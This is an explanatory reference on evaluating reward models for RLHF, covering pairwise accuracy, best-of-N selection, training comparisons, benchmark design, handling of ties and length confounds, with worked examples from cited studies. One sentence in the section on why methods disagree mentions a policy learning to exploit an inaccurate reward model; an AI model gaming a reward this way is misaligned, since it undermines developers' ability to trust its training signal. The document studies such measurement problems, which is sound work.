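# Length and other confounds in pairwise evaluation of reward models

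## What a reward model is and how two of them are compared

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers need such scores because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a good answer to an open question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying current machine-learning systems. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

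Anyone who wants to do either has to choose from many reward models. There are four common ways to find out which of two is better, and they can give different answers.

### From preference pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, and a person or a language model has labelled the better response "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to copy a language model, replace the final layers that predict the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, and train the resulting model on the pairs.

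What connects the scores to the labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r1 and r2 are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(response 1 is better) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to the prompt "What will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff?" Both debunk the myth of lemming suicide, but one is shorter and the other more thorough. Suppose, with scores invented for this reference, that reward model A gives the shorter answer 1.4 and the longer one 0.4. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, that the shorter answer is better. Reward model B gives the shorter answer 0.2 and the longer one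 2.2, which makes the probability that the longer answer is better 88%. Equal scores would give 50%.

Training makes the labelled outcomes as probable as possible by reducing the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) for each pair. If the label says that the longer lemming answer is better, the loss is 1.31 for A and 0.13 for B, so training on this pair would change A's scores much more than B's.

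The formula uses only the difference between two scores from the same model, so adding 100 to every score A produces would not change any probability. A's 1.4 and B's 2.2 are therefore not on a common scale. For this reason, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) converts scores to ranks before comparing reward models. The formula also does not guarantee that predictions made with 73% probability are right 73 times in 100. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested this for public reward models and found that the well-calibrated ones also tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

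### Four ways to compare two reward models

The comparison that takes the fewest resources is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response higher. Each observation is one preference pair. Both reward models are tested on the same prompts, responses and labels, but the source of the pairs and the people or models that label them can vary between tests. The lemming pair, with the longer answer labelled as chosen, is a discordant pair because B gets it right and A gets it wrong. Discordant pairs account for the whole difference in accuracy. If B alone is right on 60 of 1,000 pairs and A alone on 40, B leads by two percentage points, regardless of how many of the other 900 both models get right.

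Best-of-N selection is closer to actual use. The policy generates N answers to the lemming question, say 16, and A and B both score all of them. A judge, either a person or a language model, then compares A's top-scoring answer with B's and decides which is better. One observation is the judge's verdict on one prompt. The prompt, the policy and the 16 candidates stay fixed, but a new sample of 16, a different judge or a different N could reverse the verdict. A and B may also select the same answer, in which case the judge has nothing to compare.

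When answers are checkable, a program can replace the judge. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses per prompt on five benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding. They dropped prompts on which the policy got every response right or every response wrong, since no reward model could affect the result. Malik and colleagues found that strong policies got so many of their 16 responses right that selection hardly mattered, so they used a weaker policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT.

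The third method is to train with each reward model and compare the resulting policies. A developer trains the same starting policy twice, once with A's scores and once with B's. Each trained policy then writes a new answer to the lemming question, and a judge compares the two answers. The other training conditions have to stay fixed. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from human critiques, uses the same training prompts, starting policy, optimisation settings and budget for generating responses in all runs, and keeps the reward models unchanged during training. The result can still depend on randomness in training and sampling, and on the choice of algorithm and starting policy.

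A thousand verdicts on a thousand prompts describe two trained policies quite precisely, but they all come from one training run per reward model, so they provide only one observation of each reward model. Training runs are expensive, so few groups do many of them. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models on 8,000 prompts, then put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. They collected 12,190 votes in six days, about 190 for each pair of policies.

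Finally, one can ask the judge only about items on which the two reward models disagree. The lemming question came from such a comparison. Luo and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and rescaled every reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the gap in B's scores from the gap in A's, then ranked the pairs by the size of the result. If A's and B's scores both spanned ten points before rescaling, the lemming gaps (longer minus shorter) would be −0.1 for A and +0.2 for B, a discrepancy of 0.3. For each pairing of reward models, they gave the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies to the judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4. In the actual case, a reward model from the Skywork series favoured the shorter answer and the judge favoured the longer one.

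Each observation is therefore a verdict on a disputed pair, and it counts for whichever reward model agrees with the judge. The pool of responses and the judge stay fixed, but the disputed pairs depend on which two reward models are being compared, so A is tested on different pairs against C than against B. Comparing ten reward models this way took 450 judgments, whereas judging every pair of responses would have taken 10,000. On a sample of 200 disputed pairs, the majority of three human researchers agreed with the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, 94.5% of the time, so using a machine judge probably did little harm here.

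### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Most published pairwise accuracies come from benchmarks, fixed public sets of test items, and two of them will come up again and again. RewardBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, one chosen and one rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The prompts fall into four sections:

- Chat (358 prompts) sets good answers against weaker ones.
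- Chat Hard (456) has subtler differences, for instance a polished response to a slightly different question.
- Safety (740) mostly rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests, but includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, where refusing is the mistake.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets correct code against code with bugs, and reference solutions in mathematics against wrong ones.

Lambert and colleagues average over the prompts within each section, then average over the sections. In the Reasoning section, they give mathematics and code equal weight. The original release also had a fifth section of older preference test sets, which counted equally in the final score.

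By 2025 the leading reward models scored very high on this test. RewardBench 2, from many of the same researchers, is harder. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing would score 25%.

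| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A broken constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Compliance where the rubric calls for refusal |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that misses the question |
| Ties | 102 | A wrong answer to a question with several right ones |

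The Ties domain instead uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," which has seven. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so some prompts count more than others. By our calculation, one prompt in precise instruction following moves the final score by about 0.10 points, and one in Focus moves it by about 0.03. Two reward models that get the same number of prompts right can therefore get different scores.

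### Why the methods give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested the same 17 reward models on RewardBench 2, in best-of-16 selection and in training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). The last two columns below show average scores on ordinary language-model tests, and the reward models are numbered as in the paper.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO training |
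|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| No. 5 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| No. 9 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| No. 13 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nos. 4 and 5 tie on the benchmark. No. 4 does better in selection and No. 5 does better after training, but both margins are so small that they may be due to chance. No. 13 beats No. 9 by 23 points on the benchmark and by 8 in selection, yet training with No. 13 raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, while training the same policy with No. 9 raised it to 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the fact that No. 13 was built from a different language model than the policy.

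Two reward models can also differ in accuracy when the policies trained with them perform equally well. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the policies trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and InternLM2-20B-Reward both scored 1173 on Chatbot Arena's scale. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, the two reward models had accuracies of 56% and 63%, respectively.

Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, training is slow, however accurate the order is. In one experiment, they took the ground-truth reward model and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed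 version was 100% accurate by construction, so no reward model could have beaten it in best-of-N selection. Yet training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that were around 60 to 66% accurate on the policy's own responses. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because a policy can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model until the true reward stalls or falls. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the best one for training depended on the policy.

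Studies differ on how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best accuracy measures and human votes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four policies with 13 reward models, three runs each, and found correlations below 0.4, some of them negative. Differences in method help reconcile these results. Frick and colleagues used each reward model only to choose training pairs of responses (the top-scoring one and another at a random rank), so only the order of the scores could matter. Shang and colleagues used the scores themselves in reinforcement learning. They also measured success with another reward model instead of human votes, which may account for some of the gap.

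Accuracy and best-of-N selection usually agree better. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results, and *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) gives a median rank correlation of 0.86 for best-of-32 with 14 scorers. But in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with images and text, the reward model that selected best among 16 answers was the worst of the recent models at judging pairs on two other benchmarks.

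The disagreement method differs most from the others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the RewardBench 2 table of Malik and colleagues, came last of ten in the competition run by Luo and colleagues, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its disputed pairs. Where this reward model disagreed most sharply with a rival, the judge usually agreed with the rival. The percentage doesn't estimate the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts, because the method deliberately picks the most extreme disputes.

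### Confounds

A runner buys new shoes and beats her old time by ten seconds on a day with a strong tailwind. She cannot tell how much of the ten seconds came from the shoes. The wind is a confound, a factor other than the one under study that changes the measured difference.

A comparison of reward models is meant to measure the quality of their judgment, and the most obvious confound is response length. If the chosen response in every test pair were the longer one, a program that counted words would score 100%. To prevent this, Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the chosen responses are of similar length to the rejected ones, or shorter. Length is harder to control in the other methods. Even if a developer gives A and B the same prompts, policy and judge, A may select longer answers than B, or train a policy that writes them. If the judge favors long answers, A wins, and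 the verdicts alone will not show whether its answers were better.

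## Why so many comparisons end in a tie

Comparisons often end in a tie, which leaves no win for a confound to explain. Either the judge rates A's and B's answers as equal, or A and B score so closely on a long test that nobody can tell which is ahead. These ties have at least five causes, which need different remedies. For example, a finer scale can reveal a difference that a coarse one hid, but it doesn't help if A and B selected the same answer.

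| Cause of the tie | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Both reward models select the same response | Compare the selected texts before any judging |
| The judge's scale is too coarse | Measure the tied pairs more finely and see whether the new verdicts match trusted labels well over half the time |
| The responses are equally good | Ask several people or a stronger judge; their verdicts should be ties or split evenly |
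| The policies are equally good after training | Repeat the training runs, and include a deliberately bad reward model to see whether the test can detect a worse policy |
| The sample is too small | See whether the confidence interval still includes a difference large enough to matter |

The first three causes produce ties on single prompts. The last two produce a tie over a whole test.

### Both reward models select the same response

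If two reward models give their highest score to the same answer out of 16, there is nothing to judge, so the comparison is a tie. Models that chose at random among N answers would pick the same one on one prompt in N, on average. Real reward models learn from similar labels, so they probably agree more often, though changing even the random seed used in training can change which answer a model picks.

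Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained reward models to rate research ideas. They generated seven ideas for each of 60 topics, and their reward model and three rivals each selected one per topic. Two experts then compared their model's selections with each rival's. There were 22 ties with InternLM2-20B-Reward, 30 with the language model GPT-5.5 and 28 with another language model, GLM-5.2. These totals combine what the researchers call "hard ties", where both models selected the same idea, and "soft ties", where the experts found two different ideas comparable.

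Hard ties, where the two texts are identical, are better counted separately. A program can find them by comparing the texts, which saves the experts' time. Counting them separately also keeps noise out of the result, since a judge that has to pick a winner between identical texts can only guess.

### The judge's scale is too coarse

A judge can compare two answers side by side, or it can score each one separately, in which case the higher score wins. A judge that scores separately often gives both answers the same score, such as 85 out of 100, and the comparison ends in a tie.

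In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of response pairs got identical scores. In 99% of cases, the top-scoring response tied with at least one other, so selecting the highest score mostly meant breaking ties at random. This found the best response, according to reference scores supplied with the data, 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing.

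The candidates were unusually alike, which must have contributed to the ties. All four came from Llama models, and two came from the same model with the same instructions. But the reference scores tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so if those scores are right, equal quality explains at most a quarter of the ties.

To find out what the ties hid, Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. The last row below gives the share of the possible gain, which is the selected responses' improvement over random selection as a percentage of the improvement perfect selection would have achieved.

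| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The reference scores favoured one response in 3,662 of the pairs that tied under separate scoring, or about seven in eight of the ties by our calculation. Direct comparison named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% where the reference gap was small to 94.1% where it was large. GPT-5 could evidently tell most of these responses apart, although the separate scores did not show it. The gain figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

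Checking a tie takes less computation when the judge is a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every rating on the scale before it writes one down. Normally only the most probable rating counts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which two stories both get a 5 out of 5, but their probability-weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31. With a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. The correct response had the higher average in 72% of those ties.

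Adding more points to the scale did not reliably help. With 99 points, GPT-4o tied on 20% of pairs, and the average was right on 73% of those ties. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%. Rounding GPT-4o's average on the 99-point scale to a whole number did work. Only 3% of pairs then tied, and the unrounded average was right on 53% of those, hardly better than guessing. The scale is no longer the problem for these pairs, because the judge's ratings hold almost no further information about which answer is better. A stronger judge might still have found the better answer, since every RewardBench pair has one.

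Reward models that output a decimal number rarely produce ties. Xin and colleagues measured exact ties for 21 systems that score research ideas one at a time. Language models that had to give whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40 to 60% of comparisons. The two IdeaReward models tied on 0.63 to 0.70% of comparisons based on peer review, 0.57 to 1.14% of those based on citations, and 0 to 1% of those labelled by experts. Even when the researchers counted scores that differed by less than 0.1 after normalisation as ties, the rate stayed below 8%.

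### Why fewer ties need not mean better verdicts

Breaking a tie improves a comparison only if the new verdict is right more than half the time. A low tie rate is no evidence of this, because a judge that picked winners by tossing a coin would never declare a tie.

On pairs of research ideas, general-purpose reward models with decimal scores tied far less often than language models that gave whole-number ratings. Yet on the pairs based on peer review, where guessing gives 50%, four such reward models scored between 48.4% and 51.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.0% and Qwen3.8-27B 62.8%, even though each tie earned them only half a point.

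Direct comparison can also do worse than separate scoring. Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four responses and used the results to select one. GPT-5 achieved 68.6% of the possible gain this way, against 79.8% with separate scores, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3%, against 26.2%. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but they suggest that the large improvement on the 7,000 pairs may not carry over to every use.

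On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the rate of ties for first place from 99% to 29%. Selection accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the ties must have been resolved in favor of the wrong response.

Landesberg also adjusted the scores of five judges with a formula that accounted for response length. This broke many ties, and the share of the possible gain rose by 2.6 points on average. But where the adjusted scores produced a winner, agreement with the reference was 3.7 points lower than before. A developer who saw only the tie rate would have thought the judges had improved.

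### The responses are equally good

Sometimes the two responses don't differ meaningfully in quality. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) quotes a pair from a public preference dataset in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset labels the first as chosen. Across ten reward models that other researchers had trained on the dataset, the average gap in reward between the two was 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the label was probably close to random.

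People also declare ties when they have the option. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers compared 100 pairs of responses and marked 13 as "Tie/Unsure". GPT-4o had separately scored the same responses from 0 to 1, and its scores for the two responses were within 0.05 of each other on 7 of the 13 pairs and less than 0.20 apart on 11. When people mark a tie and scores on a finer scale are also close, the two responses are most likely equal in quality. One person's "unsure" is weaker evidence, since it may only mean that the question was hard.

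Developers can also use equally good responses to test reward models, as in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues combine the domain's two requirements, one on the order of the scores and one on the margin, into a weighted score.

In this invented example, a reward model scores answers to the rainbow question as red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.5 and the wrong answer brown 1.0. The order is right because every correct answer scores above brown. The margin is also large enough, since the lowest correct answer is 1.5 points above brown and the correct answers spread over only 0.5 points. A second reward model gives red 5.0, green 2.5, blue 2.0 and brown 1.5. Its order is also right, but its margin is too small, since the lowest correct answer is only 0.5 points above brown and the correct answers spread over 3.0 points. Training on the second model's scores would push a policy towards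 always saying "red" much harder than away from "brown".

The Ties domain therefore measures something that ordinary accuracy misses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, first overall with 84.1, scores 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, third overall with 80.5, scores 90.6. Ties scores also correlated relatively weakly with best-of-16 results, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the fact that none of the tasks they used tested this skill.

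In the other domains, a language model acting as a reward model can give its top rating to several responses. The same researchers then give half a point if the correct response ties for first with one other, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie.

### The policies are equally good after training

Reward models can differ clearly and still produce policies that do not. The 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO training fall into three groups:

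| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but very inaccurate | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training. The nine reward models in the top row span almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policy's scores after training with them span only 1.2 points. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the scores after training, calculated for this reference, is about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few reward models. The differences between the reward models did matter for selection, where their best-of-16 scores ranged from 48.0 to 53.8.

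Malik and colleagues deliberately trained the very inaccurate reward models on reversed labels. The policies trained with these models came out worse, one of them far below its starting point. This makes the tie more informative, because it shows that the test could detect a bad reward model but found no clear difference among the decent ones. A separate problem, mismatch with the policy, explains why the most accurate reward models are in the bottom row.

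The reason the results level off is less clear. The training procedure penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point, which may have limited the gains from any reward model. The researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, which may have raised the scores of policies trained with some weaker reward models. A policy trained directly on the same preference data, with no separate reward model, scored 60.3, so the data may have limited the scores.

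Other experiments have not ended in a tie. Xie and colleagues built four reward models from Qwen3 language models of different sizes and used each to train the same policy, with the same settings. The reward models estimated whether a response met each item in a scoring guide. Their agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, measured by macro-F1 (which weighs both possible verdicts equally), was fairly similar, but the policies were not:

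| Reward model built from | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The reward model that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger reward models gave so many responses nearly the same extreme score that the algorithm, which learns from score differences within a group of responses, had little to learn from. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training is slower when scores are close together. The experiment covers only one family of policies, and some of the differences between the trained policies may be due to chance. Still, it shows that one cannot assume decent reward models will all produce similarly good policies.

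### The sample is too small

A result that is not statistically significant is often reported as a tie, although the sample may just have been too small to detect a difference. In the selection test by Xin and colleagues, the experts preferred IdeaReward's idea to GPT-5.5's on 19 topics and GPT-5.5's on 11, with 30 ties. IdeaReward won 63.3% of the decided topics, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.7% to 80.0%. That range includes both a slight disadvantage and a large lead for IdeaReward, so the test does not show that the two are equally good.

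To show that two reward models are equal for practical purposes, a developer has to specify beforehand the range of differences too small to matter. If the whole confidence interval for the difference between the models lies within that range, they can be treated as equal. If the interval extends beyond the range on either side, the test is inconclusive and needs more prompts, especially when many prompts end in ties.

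### Dropping ties, splitting them or modelling them

Suppose a judge compares the answers selected by A and B on 1,000 prompts. A wins 220, B wins 180 and 600 are ties. If the developer drops the ties, A's win rate is 220 / 400 = 55%. If each tie counts as half a win for both sides, it is (220 + 300) / 1,000 = 52%.

The two figures are equally strong evidence that A is better, though the second looks much less impressive. Ties don't change A's lead in wins, and they add almost no noise. Without the ties, A leads by 40 wins. If A and B are really equal, the standard error of that lead is √400 = 20, so the test statistic is 40 / 20 = 2.0. With half credit, each prompt contributes 1, 0.5 or 0. These values have a standard deviation of 0.316, so the standard error of their average is 0.316 / √1,000 = 0.010. A's average is 0.020 above 0.5, so the test statistic is again 2.0.

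Mixing the two methods gives misleading results. Treating the 52% as the result of 1,000 coin tosses gives a standard error of 0.016 and a test statistic of 1.3, so the difference would be missed. Treating the 55% as if it came from 1,000 decided prompts gives a test statistic of 3.2, which makes the difference look far more certain than it is.

Which win rate to report depends on why the prompts tied. If the responses were identical or equally good, 52% describes A's practical advantage across all prompts, and 55% exaggerates it. If the judge's scale was too coarse and a finer one would have split the 600 ties in the same proportion as the other prompts, the true figure is 55%. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties is safest.

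Ties that come from the reward model need different treatment. When a reward model gives both responses in a preference pair the same score, it has failed to choose, and dropping the pair would hide that failure. Half credit is therefore the better rule for pairwise accuracy. In the table of 7,000 pairs, separate scoring looks almost as accurate as direct comparison when ties are left out (75.2% against 81.1%), but much less accurate when they get half credit (60.5% against 80.6%).

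The third option is to model ties explicitly. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry formula for this purpose in 1967. Applied to A and B, with a and b as their strengths, it gives

P(A wins) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + θ exp(b))

P(B wins) = exp(b) / (exp(b) + θ exp(a))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

θ is at least 1 and describes how readily the judge declares a tie. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In the example, the best fit is θ = 4.02 and a − b = 0.125. Setting θ back to 1 with the same gap gives A a 53.1% chance of winning a forced choice, which falls between the other two estimates. A likelihood-ratio test of whether a and b differ again gives a statistic equivalent to 2.0, so modelling ties adds no evidence about which model is ahead in a two-way comparison. It can be more useful with many reward models, where tie rates vary from pair to pair.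 The formula treats ties as close calls, so it makes sense to remove identical selections before fitting it.

How ties are handled matters more when people's choices serve as training data. If annotators had to pick a winner on the 600 tied prompts and did so at random, A would win about 520 of 1,000, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would estimate the gap as 0.080 instead of 0.125. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the Rao–Kupper formula describes the true preferences, replacing ties with random choices always shrinks a non-zero gap, and they propose a correction. They tested their approach with ties labelled by language models because datasets in which people could mark a tie were scarce.

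## How response length distorts the comparison

If one reward model favours long answers more than another does, the mix of long and short answers in a test can put it ahead or behind, or make the two look equal. Such a tie looks like one caused by a small sample, but more data of the same kind would not resolve it.

### A lead that reverses

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 preference pairs, the chosen response is longer than the rejected one in 700 pairs and shorter in 300.

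| | Right when the chosen response is longer | Right when the chosen response is shorter | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy if both groups count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (630 of 700) | 40% (120 of 300) | 75.0% | 65% |
| B | 78% (546 of 700) | 66% (198 of 300) | 74.4% | 72% |

Over all pairs, A leads by 0.6 points, which is well within what chance could produce. When both groups count equally, B leads by seven points, about three times the standard error if the two models' errors are independent.

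A picks the longer response in 810 pairs, 630 times correctly and 180 times wrongly, while B picks it in 648. Because the labels favour the longer response in 700 pairs, A's tendency to pick it gains more points than it loses. Always picking the longer response would score 70%. If each model's accuracy stays the same both on pairs where the chosen response is longer and on pairs where it is shorter, A beats B on any test set where the chosen response is longer in more than 68.4% of pairs, and loses to B below that share.

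Which average is right depends on whether longer answers really are better in the intended use. If they are better 70% of the time, 75.0% and 74.4% are fair forecasts. If the annotators picked long answers because they looked thorough, equal weights give a more accurate estimate.

### Labels, scores and verdicts

Length affects a comparison at three points, starting with the labels. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that annotators are instructed to choose the more informative response, which is usually the longer one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 common preference datasets in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* and found that chosen responses were generally longer than rejected ones. In RewardBench, chosen responses tend to be shorter by design, so a preference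 for long responses lowers a reward model's score there but would raise it on most preference data.

Reward models' own scores also vary with length. Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based purely on length could reproduce most of the improvements that RLHF achieved with the reward models of the time, according to *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). That result is now dated, and some newer reward models are biased towards shorter answers instead.

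Finally, the judge may favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The baseline is also GPT-4 Turbo, and it scores 50% against itself. Telling the same model to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

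These effects can compound when the labels, the reward model and the judge all favour long answers.

### A preference for length or for information

A judge that favours longer answers may be responding to length itself or to the information that longer answers usually carry. Hu and colleagues separate the two by splitting the quality of an answer, as the judge sees it, into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

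Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length.

To test the split between desirability and information mass, they gave GPT-4 extra instructions and had it compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. They first changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Repeating the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, pushed the win rate below 50%. Asking for long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate substantially. They then changed information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, with no instruction that would harm desirability. The concise answers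 won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 65.8%.

This judge evidently did not reward length itself, because the repeated and padded answers were long without being more informative, and they lost. The comparison between the concise and detailed answers is weaker evidence. Those answers differed in both length and information, so the result cannot show which mattered.

Human judges favored detailed answers over concise ones about as strongly as GPT-4 did. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 people with expertise in language models and had five of them judge each answer. The judges preferred the concise answers 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%, a gap of 51 points, compared with 50 for GPT-4.

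More information does not always help, though. One instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the whole benchmark within set word limits:

| Average length in words | Win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
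| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

They attribute the fall among the longest answers to a loss of desirability, such as lower consistency. A correction that assumes a linear effect of length would be wrong for those answers. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this reason, because those methods minimise a correlation coefficient, which measures only linear effects.

Correcting for length is justified when reward model A beats reward model B by selecting padded answers that happen to please the judge. But if A wins because the answers it selects tell users more, the correction also removes some real quality.

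### Tests that change length but not correctness

One way to isolate the effect of length is to use questions with a right answer, since a padded correct answer is still correct. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a version of the correct answer that a language model had expanded (477 words). The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

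| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, does no better than chance unless the correct answer is padded, while the four newer models do worse when it is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' drop to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and they think this curation overcorrected. The model that padded the answers was small and may have introduced mistakes, in which case the reward models were right to score some of the padded answers lower.

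The last two rows show a reversal like the one in the invented example. AllenAI-Llama-8B leads Skywork-Llama-8B by 6.0 points when the correct answers are concise and trails it by 11.5 when they are verbose.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle, with 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

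Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting. In the chat section, the concise correct responses average 40 tokens and the detailed ones average 351. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy is measured on the three where the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy on the three where the styles match, and hard accuracy on the three where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

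| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
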